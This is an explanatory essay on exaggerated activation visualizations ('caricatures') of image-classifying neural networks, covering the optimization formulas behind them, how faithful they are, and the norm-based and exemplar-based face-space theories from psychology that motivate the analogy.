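# Do exaggerated activation visualizations reveal or distort what a network represents?

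## What it means to exaggerate a network's response

An exaggerated activation visualization is an image that makes a neural network respond as it did to an earlier image, but more strongly. Researchers compute such images to find out what information about a picture the network carries. In *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015) did this with a photograph of a red fox and VGG-M, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. They picked one stage of the network, recorded its response to the photograph, and then altered the pixels step by step to strengthen that response. At the earliest stages, this only saturated the colors. At later stages, it strengthened long straight structures, then round ones, then the fox's head. At the last stages, the picture became a mixture of fox heads, several of them in the background,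 where the photograph had none.

Mahendran and Vedaldi called these pictures caricatures. A caricaturist enlarges whatever is unusual about a face, and the drawing can still look unmistakably like the sitter. If the fox pictures work the same way, the extra heads show what the network took from the photograph. Otherwise, they may reflect the exaggeration more than how the network ordinarily processes foxes.

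### Layers, units and activation vectors

An image classifier is a long calculation that turns the pixel values of a photograph into a score for each category. It runs in stages called layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of the layer before. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), the Google blog post that inspired the fox pictures, gives 10 to 30 layers as typical. Early layers respond to edges and corners, middle layers to shapes such as a door or a leaf, and the last few to whole buildings or trees. The network learns these detectors through training, which adjusts its parameters over millions of examples until the classifications are correct.

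A unit is one element of a layer. In the simplest case, it multiplies each incoming number by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant, and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. That output is the unit's activation. In a convolutional network such as VGG-M, many layers run the same detector at every position in the image, and researchers call each detector a channel. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) picture a layer's response as a cube of numbers, with two sides for position in the image and the third for the channel. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) note in *Don't trust your eyes* that "unit" can mean either a single neuron or a whole channel.

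The activation vector is the list of numbers that a layer's units produce for one input. In some late layers of the networks that Mahendran and Vedaldi studied, this list has 4,096 entries. One can think of it as an arrow with a direction and a length, in a space with one dimension per unit.

Suppose a layer has only three units, which respond to fur, to round dark spots and to straight edges, and the fox photograph produces (3, 4, 0). The length of this vector is the square root of 3² + 4² + 0², which is 5. Its direction is the mix of three parts fur to four parts dark spots, with no straight edges. An image that produces (6, 8, 0) has the same mix at twice the length. An image that produces (4, 3, 0) has the original length but a different mix, and its direction differs by about 16 degrees.

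Exaggerating the response to the fox means searching for an image whose vector is close to (6, 8, 0). There may be no image that produces exactly that vector. The search might end at (7, 8, 2), which is more than twice as long as the original vector and points about 11 degrees away from it. It also includes a small response to straight edges, which the original lacked. These lengths are measured from zero. Measuring from the average activation over many images instead would change what the procedure exaggerates.

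### From activations back to images

An activation vector is hard for a person to interpret as a list of numbers. Feature visualization tries to give it meaning by building an image from it. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) describes this as the reverse of the usual process, in which a network turns an image into a vector. To build the image, a computer calculates for every pixel whether a small change would raise or lower the chosen response, adjusts all the pixels slightly to raise it, and repeats.

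In *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) trace the idea of studying a unit through the images that activate it to the 1950s, when the neuroscientists Hubel and Wiesel showed pictures to a cat while recording from its visual cortex and found a cell that fired strongly at edges of a certain orientation. Researchers can study a network the same way, by running many photographs through it and keeping the ones that activate a unit most strongly. But photographs contain many things at once, so if a unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, the photograph alone doesn't show whether it is responding to the bird or the branch.

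*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) argues that building the image from scratch helps separate what raises a unit's response from what merely tends to accompany it, because the search adds only what raises the response. But an unrestricted search usually produces fine-grained noise that activates the unit strongly and resembles nothing recognizable. Practitioners therefore add a natural-image prior, meaning any penalty or constraint that keeps the result similar to photographs. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that these hand-made constraints may introduce biases from outside the network, so that some of what a viewer sees comes from the constraint.

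The picture also depends on the target of the search. Activation maximization raises the response of one chosen unit, channel or direction. Feature inversion looks for an image whose activation vector matches that of a given photograph, with no exaggeration. An activation caricature, such as the fox, uses the photograph's vector as the pattern and looks for an image that produces a similar but more extreme one. Mordvintsev and colleagues describe the resulting feedback, in which a cloud that looks slightly like a bird is changed to look more like one, which strengthens the network's response to birds, so the next change makes the cloud look even more like a bird.

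*Research: Caricatures*, a GitHub note that Chris Olah labels unpublished research, gives two reasons to prefer caricatures over pictures of single units. First, a caricature uses the whole vector, so it doesn't depend on which unit the researcher picked, and it can be useful even where no single unit matches a recognizable concept. Second, researchers can compare networks by feeding the same photograph to both.

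Such pictures can reveal surprises. When Mordvintsev and colleagues visualized the category "dumbbell" in one of their networks, the dumbbells had muscular arms attached. The researchers suggested that the training photographs may never have shown a dumbbell without someone holding it. If so, the network should respond less strongly to a dumbbell lying alone on a floor than to one being held, which can be tested.

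### Three ways for a picture to be faithful

Whether a picture is faithful to a network depends on what one wants from it, and at least three different demands are in play.

One demand, concerning *encoding*, is that the picture should show what distinguishes this input's code from those of other inputs. If dogs, wolves and foxes all score high on fur, a faithful exaggeration of the fox should bring out what distinguishes it from the others, not just add more fur. A strong response doesn't guarantee this. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of the hartebeest, an African antelope. An image that maximizes the "hartebeest" output will probably also drive the "impala" output strongly because the animals look alike, so it may fail to show what is particular to the hartebeest unit.

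Someone who has seen the picture should also be able to *predict* how the network will respond to ordinary inputs, meaning inputs like those it was trained on or those people use it on. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) includes a test of this kind. The evidence about a feature includes photographs that activate it strongly or weakly and reconstructions in which the researchers turned it up or down. One prompt is for writing a one-sentence description of the feature from that evidence, and another is for choosing which of two images activates the feature more, using only the description.

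The third demand, on *processing*, is that the network should handle the picture by the same internal steps as ordinary inputs. For a unit that responds to cats, Geirhos and colleagues explain, the visualization should activate much the same units along the way as photographs of cats do. The search does not ensure this by itself, because it scores a picture only by how strongly it activates the chosen neuron. *What is Missing?* (2026) describes feature visualization as reducing the network to a single causal path, from the input to that neuron, and then seeking the input that maximizes the neuron's activation.

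Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, draw a similar distinction for explanations in general. An explanation has behavioral faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatory faithfulness if its intermediate steps match the model's activations layer by layer. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) uses the same definition. This distinction closely but not exactly matches the one between prediction and processing, since a picture is not a step-by-step account.

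A picture can meet one of these demands and fail the other. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert visualized a unit in GoogLeNet, another image classifier, that responds mostly to fur texture. Their first picture showed two eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggests that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. When they ran the search again with an extra term that forced several results to differ from one another, some of the new pictures had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upward. The photographs that activated the unit included one of a spoon with roughly the color and texture of dog fur. The first picture does tolerably well on encoding, because it contains the texture that drives the unit. It fails on prediction, because a viewer couldn't tell from it that the eyes are dispensable or guess that the spoon would activate the unit.

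An exaggerated picture can also help a viewer predict what activates a unit while misrepresenting how the unit processes a photograph. Suppose a unit adds the outputs of two earlier units, one for pointed ears and one for orange color. A fox photograph yields 3 from the ears unit and 1 from the color unit, for a total of 4. An exaggerated picture yields 2 from the ears unit and 18 from the color unit, for a total of 20. A viewer who sees an orange, fox-like shape in the picture will correctly predict that photographs of foxes activate the unit. But nearly all of the response to the picture comes from the color unit, which supplied only a quarter of the response to the photograph.

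In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) make a related point about language models with a deliberately absurd example, a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the model and would do better at their task, but the highlights would reveal nothing about how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg also insist on separating faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people. They argue that faithfulness should be a matter of degree, since any interpretation approximates the model and so loses something. This seems right for pictures too, so it is more useful to ask how faithful a caricature is, in which sense, and for which inputs, than whether it is faithful at all.

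### The argument from face caricatures

The comparison with drawn caricatures gives a reason to expect an exaggerated picture to be more informative than an accurate one, and the argument has five premises.

1. The optimization moves the image's code along the direction that distinguishes this image from others.
2. People recognize caricatures because the visual system encodes a face's distinctive differences, so enlarging those differences enlarges the very thing it encodes.
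3. Artificial networks encode images in a comparable way.
4. A stronger response means more of the same content, and the same processing produces it.
5. A person who looks at the resulting picture can read it correctly.

If all five hold, the fox caricature shows what the network encodes about the fox, and shows it more legibly than the photograph does.

This is a reconstruction of reasoning that authors usually leave implicit. Olah's note offers caricatures as a way to "get a sense of how the network understood" an input, then moves directly to their uses. Recent papers that don't appeal to caricature make a similar inference from what produces a strong response to what the network represents. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) optimizes an image to raise the summed activation of the neurons behind a prediction, and takes the result to represent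 the features those neurons encode. *SALVE* (2025) applies activation maximization to features from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that re-describes activation vectors in terms of a few active features at a time. The resulting image is supposed to reveal the visual pattern that a feature has learned to detect. Both inferences require something like the fourth premise, and the images are useful to a human reader only if the fifth holds too.

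*Sensory Optimization* (Evans, 2019), a paper about art, explicitly compares caricature with Deep Dream, the technique from *Inceptionism* that amplifies the response of an entire layer. Evans asks whether people need a special adaptation or cultural training to make and understand stylized pictures, or whether ordinary object recognition is enough. Networks trained almost entirely on photographs can help test this because they have seen very little art. In Evans's main example, Deep Dream turns a photograph of meatballs into dog heads, yet the two images look much the same from a distance. Evans likens this to caricature because small changes to the photograph evoke a great deal, just as a caricature uses a small amount of visual information to evoke a particular person.

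That claim is about economy of means, and it is weaker than the five-premise argument. Evans comes closer to that argument in a footnote on earlier writers, who tied the vividness of caricature to diagnostic features, such as the stripes that distinguish a tiger from other animals. Evans also comes closer in remarking that Deep Dream images reflect the distinctions most important to the network. A network trained on ImageNet, a photograph collection with 120 breeds of dog, produces many dogs, whereas one trained on a collection of places produces arches and windows. On that reading, the dog heads reveal something about the network's training but little about what was distinctive in the meatballs.

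The first premise is geometric, and one can check it by calculation once the exaggeration's starting point is clear. The second comes from the psychology of faces, where researchers represent each face as a point in a "face-space" and disagree about whether the average face has a special role there. The third needs evidence from networks themselves. Together these three support faithfulness in the encoding sense. The processing sense requires the fourth, and prediction depends heavily on the fifth. A caricature of the fox could follow the distinguishing direction perfectly and still mislead a viewer who took its many heads to mean that the network responds best to packs of foxes.

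## How the exaggerated image is computed

The caricature argument assumes that the search moves an image's activation vector along the direction that distinguishes it from others. Whether this happens depends on the score that guides the search, and researchers have used several quite different ones. Mahendran and Vedaldi fit most of them into a single formula. Write y for the activation vector that a candidate image produces at the chosen layer, and h for a target vector. The computer looks for the image with the smallest value of

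prior(image) + C × loss(y, h)

The first term is the natural-image prior, written as a penalty. The loss is small when y has the property the researcher wants, and the constant C sets how much the loss weighs relative to the prior. Inversion, activation maximization and caricatures differ mainly in the loss. The search is much the same in each case and takes about 300 steps.

### Keeping the image close to photographs

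Mahendran and Vedaldi's prior has three parts. The simplest limits the range of pixel values. Without this limit, the search could strengthen a response just by increasing the contrast, because in a network with no normalization layers (layers that rescale activations to a standard range), multiplying every pixel by some factor raises the activations by the same factor. The second part, total variation, adds up the differences between neighboring pixels, so it penalizes speckle much more than smooth patches. The third, jitter, randomly shifts the image by a few pixels before each step, so a pattern that works only at one exact position gains little. In practice, jitter makes the structures in the image larger and crisper.

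*Feature Visualization* traces part of the speckle that these penalties suppress to layers that skip or pool pixels. When the computer works backward through such a layer to calculate how to change each pixel, the layer leaves a checkerboard pattern in the result. A stronger remedy is a learned prior, such as a second network, trained on photographs, that generates the candidate images. Learned priors produce the images that look most like photographs, but they also increase the risk that what a viewer sees comes from the prior.

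Mahendran and Vedaldi tested whether the simpler penalties help by showing 13 people pairs of inversions made with no prior, a weak one or a strong one, and asking which picture's content was easier to understand. Using some prior always did better than using none, and people favored a strong one for the deepest layers. Strengthening the prior made inversions match the target much less closely for early layers but hardly affected the match for deep ones.

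The method has changed little since. *SALVE* maximizes the activation of one feature minus penalties on large pixel values and total variation, and randomly transforms the image before each step. Some newer methods are more constrained. *VITAL* (2025), for example, matches the statistics of real photographs instead of maximizing an activation.

### From matching a response to exceeding it

In inversion, h is the activation vector of a photograph, and the loss is the squared distance between y and h, divided by the squared length of h:

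|y − h|² / |h|²

This loss penalizes a response that is too strong as much as one that is too weak by the same amount, so it does not encourage exaggeration. The search starts from random noise, so any information about the particular photograph must come through h. With enough weight on the loss, Mahendran and Vedaldi kept the error between 10 and 20 percent even at the deepest layers of AlexNet, another image classifier.

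To go beyond matching, the method replaces the distance with an inner product, y·h, which multiplies each entry of y by the corresponding entry of h and adds up the results. The loss becomes −(y·h)/Z, where Z is a fixed number that keeps the loss on a similar scale to the prior. Lowering this loss means raising the inner product, which has no upper limit of its own because a longer vector in the same direction always scores better.

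Activation maximization is the simplest case. The target has a 1 for the chosen unit and 0 everywhere else, so y·h is that unit's activation. Nguyen and colleagues credit the method to Erhan, Bengio and others. *Feature Visualization* lists several variants, which raise the activation of one neuron at one position in the image, the activation of a channel at all positions, or the score for a category. For a category, the search can raise either the raw score or the probability the network calculates from all the scores. The probability for "fox" can rise because the evidence for other animals falls, without the picture becoming more fox-like. Raw scores gave better pictures, perhaps for this reason, although *Feature Visualization* also suggests that the probability may simply be harder to optimize.

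The target can also be a direction in activation space that no single unit represents. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) uses concept activation vectors, which are directions that stand for a concept such as "car". In ResNet-50, another image classifier, raising the inner product between the activations and the car direction produced boxy objects at earlier layers and whole sections of cars at later ones.

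For a caricature, Mahendran and Vedaldi take the photograph's own activation vector, replace its negative entries with zero, and use the result as h. Setting Z to the squared length of h makes (y·h)/Z equal 1 for the original photograph and 2 for an image with twice the response along h. If we consider only the fox photograph's units for fur and round dark spots, with h = (3, 4), then Z is 25. Doubling both responses to (6, 8) gives an inner product of 50 and a score of 2. But (10, 5) gets the same score, even though it mostly adds fur instead of strengthening both responses in proportion.

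The search also starts from the photograph instead of from noise. Details that the layer ignores can remain in the picture because nothing in the loss removes them. A caricature is therefore weaker evidence of what a layer retains than an inversion is.

DeepDream is closely related to a caricature but has no fixed target. Its score is the sum of the squares of all the activations in a layer, which is |y|², the squared length of y. The quickest way to increase |y|² is to move y in the direction it already points. So the first step from a photograph is the same, apart from its size, as the first step of an inner-product caricature whose target is the photograph's full activation vector.

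After that, the caricature and DeepDream can diverge. Suppose dark spots are easier to add than fur, and the first few steps change the response from (3, 4) to (3, 6). The caricature still weights fur and spots 3 to 4, but DeepDream now weights them 3 to 6, which favors spots even more. This feedback turns a vaguely bird-like cloud into a bird. It also makes DeepDream a poor record of what the original photograph contained, since the target drifts toward whatever the network responds to most readily.

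### The fox pictures beside their inversions

Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted the same fox photograph at each layer, and the results affect how the caricatures should be interpreted. Inversion from the first few layers recovers the photograph almost exactly. Inversions from later convolutional layers keep the details of this particular fox but become increasingly blurred. The 4,096-unit layers produce images that combine fox parts similar but not identical to those in the photograph. Even the last layer, whose 1,000 entries are category scores, preserves some details of the individual fox.

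At the earliest layers, the caricature only saturates the colors, although the activation vector contains nearly all the information in the photograph. The exaggeration raises the response in an easy way and leaves most of the layer's information out of the image. Someone who saw only the caricature might wrongly conclude that these layers encode little besides color.

The extra fox heads from the late layers look more defensible. When Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted photographs of a monkey and a spoonbill from a late layer of VGG-VD, a deeper network, the results also contained several copies of the animal or its parts, at different positions and sizes, even though no exaggeration was involved. They conclude that the deepest layers treat the original image and some scrambled collections of its parts as equivalent. So the extra heads probably reflect a real property of the network, that these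 layers record the number and positions of heads only loosely. This looseness may allow exaggeration to add heads, if each one raises the response a little more.

### Rewarding length and direction together

An inner product alone can drift toward whichever active unit is easiest to raise. Lucid, an open-source library for feature visualization, uses a score that counters this. Olah posted the note on caricatures in Lucid's code repository as issue 121, under the name colah. The note describes what a caricature should do without giving a formula, but *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* prints one:

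score = (y·h)^(p+1) / (|y| |h|)^p

Here |y| and |h| are the lengths of the two vectors. Because y·h equals |y| |h| times the cosine of the angle between them, this is the same as

score = |h| × |y| × cosine^(p+1)

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The score rises with the length of the response and falls as its direction moves away from the target. A larger p penalizes a wrong direction more steeply. The formula measures length and direction from zero, not from the average response.

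Suppose the search can reach two images. Image A produces (6, 8), which is exactly twice h = (3, 4). Image B produces (20, 5), a much longer vector that consists mostly of the fur component and points 39 degrees away from h.

| Power p | Score of A, (6, 8) | Score of B, (20, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (inner product alone) | 50 | 80 |
| 1 | 50 | 62 |
| 2 | 50 | 48 |
| 4 | 50 | 29 |

With the inner product alone, B scores far higher than A. A scores slightly higher at p = 2 and clearly higher at p = 4. But no value of p guarantees the right direction, because the score always grows in proportion to length. Even at p = 4, an image with the same mix as B but 1.8 times the response would score 52, which is higher than A's score.

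The score could instead ignore the vector's length and reward only its angle to the target direction. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that this often produces high-frequency artifacts like those in adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a network. Adding random transformations produced usable pictures with exaggerated features of the target concepts, such as cars and horses. So a picture can look exaggerated even when the score doesn't reward a longer vector. Another problem with using only the angle is that an image can match the direction perfectly while barely activating anything.

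The effect of the power also depends on whether it applies to the cosine or the inner product. The programmer mayukhdeb describes trying the squared distance first, learning little from the results, and then multiplying the cosine by a power of the inner product. Raising the power in that version favors length. With a power of 2, A scores 2,500 and B about 4,970. People call the pictures from both formulas caricatures, but raising the power has opposite effects in the two.

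### Whether the choice of units matters

Olah calls caricatures "basis-free", meaning that they would stay the same if one rotated activation space, replacing each unit with a mixture of the old ones. This is correct for Lucid's score. The score depends only on lengths and angles, which a rotation doesn't change, so each image keeps its score and the same image scores highest. The same is true of the squared distance used in inversion and DeepDream's sum of squares, but not of activation maximization, because the chosen unit corresponds to a different direction after a rotation.

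A layer can also be redescribed by rescaling its units rather than rotating its axes. Suppose an engineer multiplies the output of the fur unit by 10 and divides the weights that the next layer applies to it by 10. The two changes cancel, so the network gives the same answers for every image. The target is now (30, 4), image A produces (60, 8), and image B produces (200, 5). At p = 4, A scored 50 and B scored 29 before the change, but now A scores 1,832 and B about 5,880. The caricature of the same photograph would therefore become mostly fur, even though the network still computes the same function.

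*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* reports that "whitening" activation space can improve the pictures, for reasons not yet fully understood. Whitening stretches and recombines the units until activations across a large set of images vary by the same amount in every direction. It would undo the engineer's change, because a fur unit with outputs ten times as large also varies ten times as much. If we measure both lengths and angles in whitened space, the caricature no longer depends on the scale of individual units. It is still partly arbitrary, because it depends on the images used to measure the variation.

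Mahendran and Vedaldi's version changes even under rotation, because replacing negative entries with zero treats each unit separately. If the photograph produces (3, −4), their target is (3, 0). Rotating the space by 90 degrees turns the same response into (4, 3), which has no negative entries to remove, and rotating that target back gives (3, −4). Two descriptions of the same layer therefore lead to different targets. The target (3, 0) gives the second unit no weight, while (3, −4) pushes it further down.

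This isn't necessarily a defect, because many networks set negative activations to zero unit by unit before passing them on. The units therefore matter to the network's computation, not just to the researcher's analysis. *Feature Visualization* reports that random directions in activation space often yield interpretable pictures, but less often than single units do. A method that ignores the units may discard useful information.

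The rescaling example also limits Olah's other claim, that caricatures allow comparisons between networks. Feeding two networks the same photograph solves the problem that a unit in one has no obvious counterpart in the other. But if two networks can give identical answers for every image and still yield different caricatures, a difference between caricatures need not reflect a difference in what the networks compute.

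Dividing by the squared length of h removes differences in overall strength, but other differences in architecture can still affect the picture. When Mahendran and Vedaldi maximized category scores for a tree frog and several other categories, VGG-VD gave paler colors than AlexNet and VGG-M. They attribute this to VGG-VD's lack of normalization layers, but a viewer could easily mistake the pale colors for part of how the network represents frogs.

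A more reliable comparison would change one thing at a time. Olah proposed such experiments, which would vary the training data, the preprocessing or the arrangement of a network's branches to see how each affects the caricatures. The issue was still open when the owner archived the repository in April 2024.

### Whether the search reaches the direction requested

The finished image may produce a response that differs from the target. In *Inverting the Feature Visualization Process for Feedforward Neural Networks*, Reinbold and Westermann (2020) measured this difference at a middle layer of GoogLeNet with 512 channels. They used 300 targets, half of them randomly sampled mixtures of channels and half single channels. For each target, they optimized an image with Lucid's score at p = 2, then recorded the response it produced. The angle between the target and the response was typically about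 45 degrees, with wide variation. They used no natural-image prior, so a prior can't have caused the difference.

The formula allows such results. With p = 2, a response at 45 degrees scores about 35 percent of what an aligned response of the same length would. It scores higher than the best aligned response the search can find once it is more than about 2.8 times as long.

Even so, the images carried a good deal of information about the requested targets. No small change to the pixels of a finished image improves its score for the original target much further, and Reinbold and Westermann used this fact to estimate the target, typically to within about 10 degrees. They explain the result with a picture of stripes that activates a stripe detector and a cross detector equally. Replacing the stripes with crosses would activate the cross detector more strongly, so the picture represents the stripe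 detector better.

Restarting the search from the finished images, with the achieved response as the new target, changed them substantially, in many cases about as much as a random new target did. An image made for one target is therefore often a poor illustration of the response it produces.

This may be tolerable for activation maximization, since the viewer mainly wants to know what would raise the chosen unit's activation. It is a bigger problem for a caricature, because the first premise of the caricature argument doesn't hold for any image whose response has turned by 45 degrees.

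The figure probably overstates the problem for caricatures, however. The photograph already produces its own activation vector, so the search can start in exactly the right direction. No image is guaranteed to produce a random mixture of channels, and an image can match a single-channel target exactly only if the other 511 channels stay at zero. Mahendran and Vedaldi's inversions are also encouraging, since an error of 20 percent by their formula allows an angle of at most about 27 degrees. But their targets were responses that real photographs had produced, so their success doesn't show that any image produces the same mix of activations at twice the strength.

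Some mixes may have no such image. In *Optimizing For Possible Feature Combinations in Discriminative Vision Models*, Hamblin, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) tested 60 target combinations for each pair of GoogLeNet units they studied. The targets were evenly spaced around a circle, and included raising both units, lowering both, and raising one while lowering the other. They used Lucid's score with p = 4 and ran each search from five random starting points.

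How units behave together on photographs is an unreliable guide to which exaggerations are possible. One pair in an early layer responded to gratings of opposite orientation. Photographs rarely activated both units, and the search had great difficulty doing so too. Their negative correlation across photographs doesn't fully explain this, because the search could raise both members of another negatively correlated pair. Two further pairs were uncorrelated across photographs. The search could raise both units of one pair with little sacrifice, but in the second pair, raising either unit meant lowering the other in proportion.

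Such a proportional trade-off can badly distort a caricature. Suppose two units' responses are measured as fractions of their own maximums, and the fractions can't add up to more than 1. A photograph produces (0.3, 0.4). Doubling that to (0.6, 0.8) is impossible, and the strongest response with the same mix is about (0.43, 0.57). The inner product with the photograph's response is 0.36 for this balanced response but 0.40 for (0, 1), so a search that maximizes the inner product alone would reduce the first unit's response to zero. The picture would then omit a feature that was three-quarters as strong in the photograph as the one it displays. With p = 1, the score of (0, 1) falls to 0.32, below the balanced response's 0.36, but no value of p makes the doubled response possible.

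A researcher can avoid the search by editing the activation vector directly. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) describes using a sparse autoencoder to find the active features in an image's vector, multiplying them by a factor greater than 1, and converting the result back into activations. Subtracting the unamplified version gives a direction in which to push the original vector. The researcher controls the edit exactly but doesn't know whether any image would produce the edited vector. For language models, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved under practical assumptions that, almost surely, no prompt produces exactly the same activations as pushing along a direction. A caricature doesn't need an exact match, but their result is a reason not to assume that every stronger activation vector corresponds to some input.

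## Two accounts of how faces are coded

The caricature argument assumes that people recognize caricatures because the visual system encodes what is distinctive about a face. Psychologists agree that distinctiveness matters but explain this in two ways. According to norm-based accounts, the brain stores how each face differs from an average face, and a caricature exaggerates those differences. According to exemplar-based accounts, the brain stores individual faces without reference to an average, and a caricature helps because it looks less like other people's faces. The argument depends on something like the norm-based account, because if the exemplar-based account is right, a caricature could be easier to recognize than a photograph and still be a worse match to what the brain has stored.

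### Faces as points in a space

Both accounts build on face-space, which the psychologist Tim Valentine proposed in 1991. Each face is a point in a space whose dimensions are the ways faces vary, and faces that look alike lie close together. Valentine did not specify the dimensions. They might be measurements, such as face width or the distance between the eyes, or overall properties, such as age or masculinity.

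Earlier researchers mostly used schematic faces, simple drawings that differed in a few controlled ways, such as the length of the nose. In *Face-Space Models of Face Recognition*, Valentine (1999) argues for testing people on photographs of real faces instead. This method is less precise, because nobody can list the features on which real faces differ.

Face-space assumes that the values on each dimension follow a bell curve around the average, so faces are most densely packed at the center of the space and become steadily sparser further out. Typical faces lie relatively close to the center and have many near neighbors, while distinctive faces lie further out and have few.

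A viewer places a face in the space with some error, which is larger if the face appears only briefly or upside down. If the error moves a face by one unit and its nearest neighbor is 1.5 units away, the face can end up closer to the neighbor than to its own correct position, and the viewer may mistake one person for the other. This can't happen if the nearest neighbor is four units away. Distinctive faces have more distant neighbors, so they should be easier to recognize, and turning them upside down should impair recognition less. Valentine's experiments confirmed the prediction about inversion for both newly learned and famous faces, according to *Face-space*, a review by Valentine, Lewis and Hills (2014).

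Valentine and Bruce found in 1986 that people recognized distinctive celebrities faster than typical ones of equal familiarity, but took longer to decide that a distinctive face was a face and not a jumble of features. Greater attention to unusual faces could explain the first result, but it wouldn't predict the second. Face-space explains both. Typical faces have more near neighbors, which make it harder to tell one person from another but easier to tell a face from other things.

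### Deviations from an average or stored examples

Norm-based coding represents a face f by its difference from the norm n, the vector f − n. The vector's direction identifies the person, and its length gives the face's distinctiveness. With the norm at (0, 0), a face at (2, 1) might have eyes two units further apart than average and a nose one unit longer. Its 50 percent caricature lies at (3, 1.5) and its 50 percent anti-caricature at (1, 0.5). All three vectors have the same direction, and their lengths are about 2.2, 3.4 and 1.1.

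Norm-based coding was for a long time described mainly in words. Ross (2011), in *Norm- and Exemplar-Based Models of Face Recognition*, describes a mathematical version by Giese and Leopold. Each stored face responds in proportion to the cosine of the angle, measured from the norm, between it and the viewed face. The viewed face's distance from the norm then scales all the responses together. A caricature therefore activates the same stored faces as the photograph, in the same proportions but more strongly. This closely resembles the caricature argument's assumption that a stronger response in a network means more of the same content.

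In exemplar-based coding, the code for a face is its similarity to each of many stored faces, and the average has no special role. *Exemplar-based and Norm-based Models of Face Recognition* (Johnston, 1994) describes the origin as just the place where stored faces are densest. *Parametric face drawings* (Day and Davidenko, 2019) likewise describes the norm in this account as a statistical by-product of how faces cluster.

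Identifying which kind of coding a system uses requires knowing how it judges similarity. The coordinates alone aren't enough, because subtracting the norm from every face leaves their positions relative to one another unchanged. For example, two faces at (2, 1) and (1, 2) are about 1.4 apart whether the norm is at (0, 0) or (1, 1), so an exemplar-based system treats them the same way in both cases. But moving the norm from (0, 0) to (1, 1) increases the angle between the faces, measured from the norm, from about 37 degrees to 90, so a norm-based system that relies on direction treats them as much less alike.

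Valentine and colleagues make the same distinction and call a face-space norm-based only if its measure of similarity uses the norm. Some authors use the term more loosely. Ross points out that in a few supposedly norm-based models the norm is only the origin of the coordinates, so these models should make the same predictions as exemplar-based ones.

Even with strict definitions, the two accounts are hard to tell apart by experiment, because faces are sparser further from the norm. People might recognize a distinctive face easily because it is far from the norm, or because it has few neighbors. They might classify a typical face quickly because it is near the norm, or because it is near many stored faces. A caricature is both further from the norm and in a sparser region. Rhodes (1987), in *Identification and ratings of caricatures*, took people's quick recognition of caricatures to be consistent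 with comparison to a norm, but that result alone is also consistent with comparison to stored examples.

Studies of children may help separate the effects of distance from those of density. Johnston describes experiments with Ellis on people aged 5 to 20. The usual memory advantage for distinctive faces was absent at age 5 and fully present only from age 9, but even the 5-year-olds classified typical faces as faces more quickly than distinctive ones. Young children know relatively few faces, so perhaps even typical faces have no neighbors close enough to cause confusion but still lie nearer the norm. Johnston thought exemplar-based coding in the same sparse space explained the results less well, because the classification advantage should have shrunk along with the differences in density. This is only weak evidence for a norm, because it depends on guesses about how children's face-space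 differs from adults'.

### What counts as similar

Researchers have proposed several measures of similarity, which give different results for caricatures. In the table, the norm is at (0, 0), the target is a stored face at (2, 1), and its rival is another stored face at (1, 2). Each cell gives the viewed face's similarity to the target and then to the rival.

| Face on view | Inner product | Cosine ÷ distance | exp(−distance²) |
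|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-caricature (1, 0.5) | 2.5 and 2 | 0.89 and 0.53 | 0.29 and 0.11 |
| Veridical image (2, 1) | 5 and 4 | unlimited and 0.57 | 1 and 0.14 |
| Caricature (3, 1.5) | 7.5 and 6 | 0.89 and 0.39 | 0.29 and 0.014 |

Valentine originally suggested that norm-based similarity depends on comparing vectors, and some authors took this to mean multiplying them, which gives the inner product. By this measure, the caricature is more similar to the stored target (7.5) than the target's veridical image is (5). This seems to be a simple explanation of why caricatures are easy to recognize.

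However, the caricature also becomes more similar to the rival. It scores 6 against the rival, while the rival's own veridical image would score only 5. Valentine and colleagues object to the inner product because it makes two different faces seem more alike whenever one of them becomes more distinctive. The ratio between the two scores is 1.25 in every row of the table, so the inner product predicts a caricature advantage only if recognition depends on the strength of the target's response or the gap between the two scores, rather than their ratio.

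The scores that guide activation caricatures use the same quantity, so they also rise with the length of the vector. This is a defect in a theory of similarity, because nothing should resemble a face more than the face itself. Visualizations partly depend on it, since a search can exaggerate a response only if the score keeps rising as the response grows past the original, but it also means that a high score can't be evidence of a close match.

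Byatt and Rhodes proposed a measure in 1998 that avoids the problem. It divides the cosine of the angle between two faces, measured from the norm, by the distance between them. In *Coding spatial variations in faces and simple shapes*, Rhodes, Carey and colleagues (1998) give it as

similarity = k × cosine / distance

where k is a constant, set to 1 in the table. The distance from a face to itself is zero, so a perfect match has unlimited similarity. The caricature and the anti-caricature are both less similar to the target than the veridical image is, and equally so. A sideways change of the same size does more damage, because it also changes the direction. Moving the target to (2.5, 0) gives a similarity of 0.80 instead of 0.89.

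Some evidence supports this difference between directions. Valentine and colleagues cite an experiment by Ross, Hancock and Lewis in which people compared pairs of faces that differed by the same physical amount. Changes along the line from the average face were harder to detect than changes at an angle to it. Distance alone can't explain this, unless the brain uses different dimensions from those of the images.

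The usual exemplar-based measure of similarity uses only the distance between faces. Similarity is greatest for identical faces and falls with distance along a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve, as in e^(−distance²), where e is about 2.72. This measure is the closest counterpart to feature inversion, because an image that minimizes the squared distance also maximizes the similarity.

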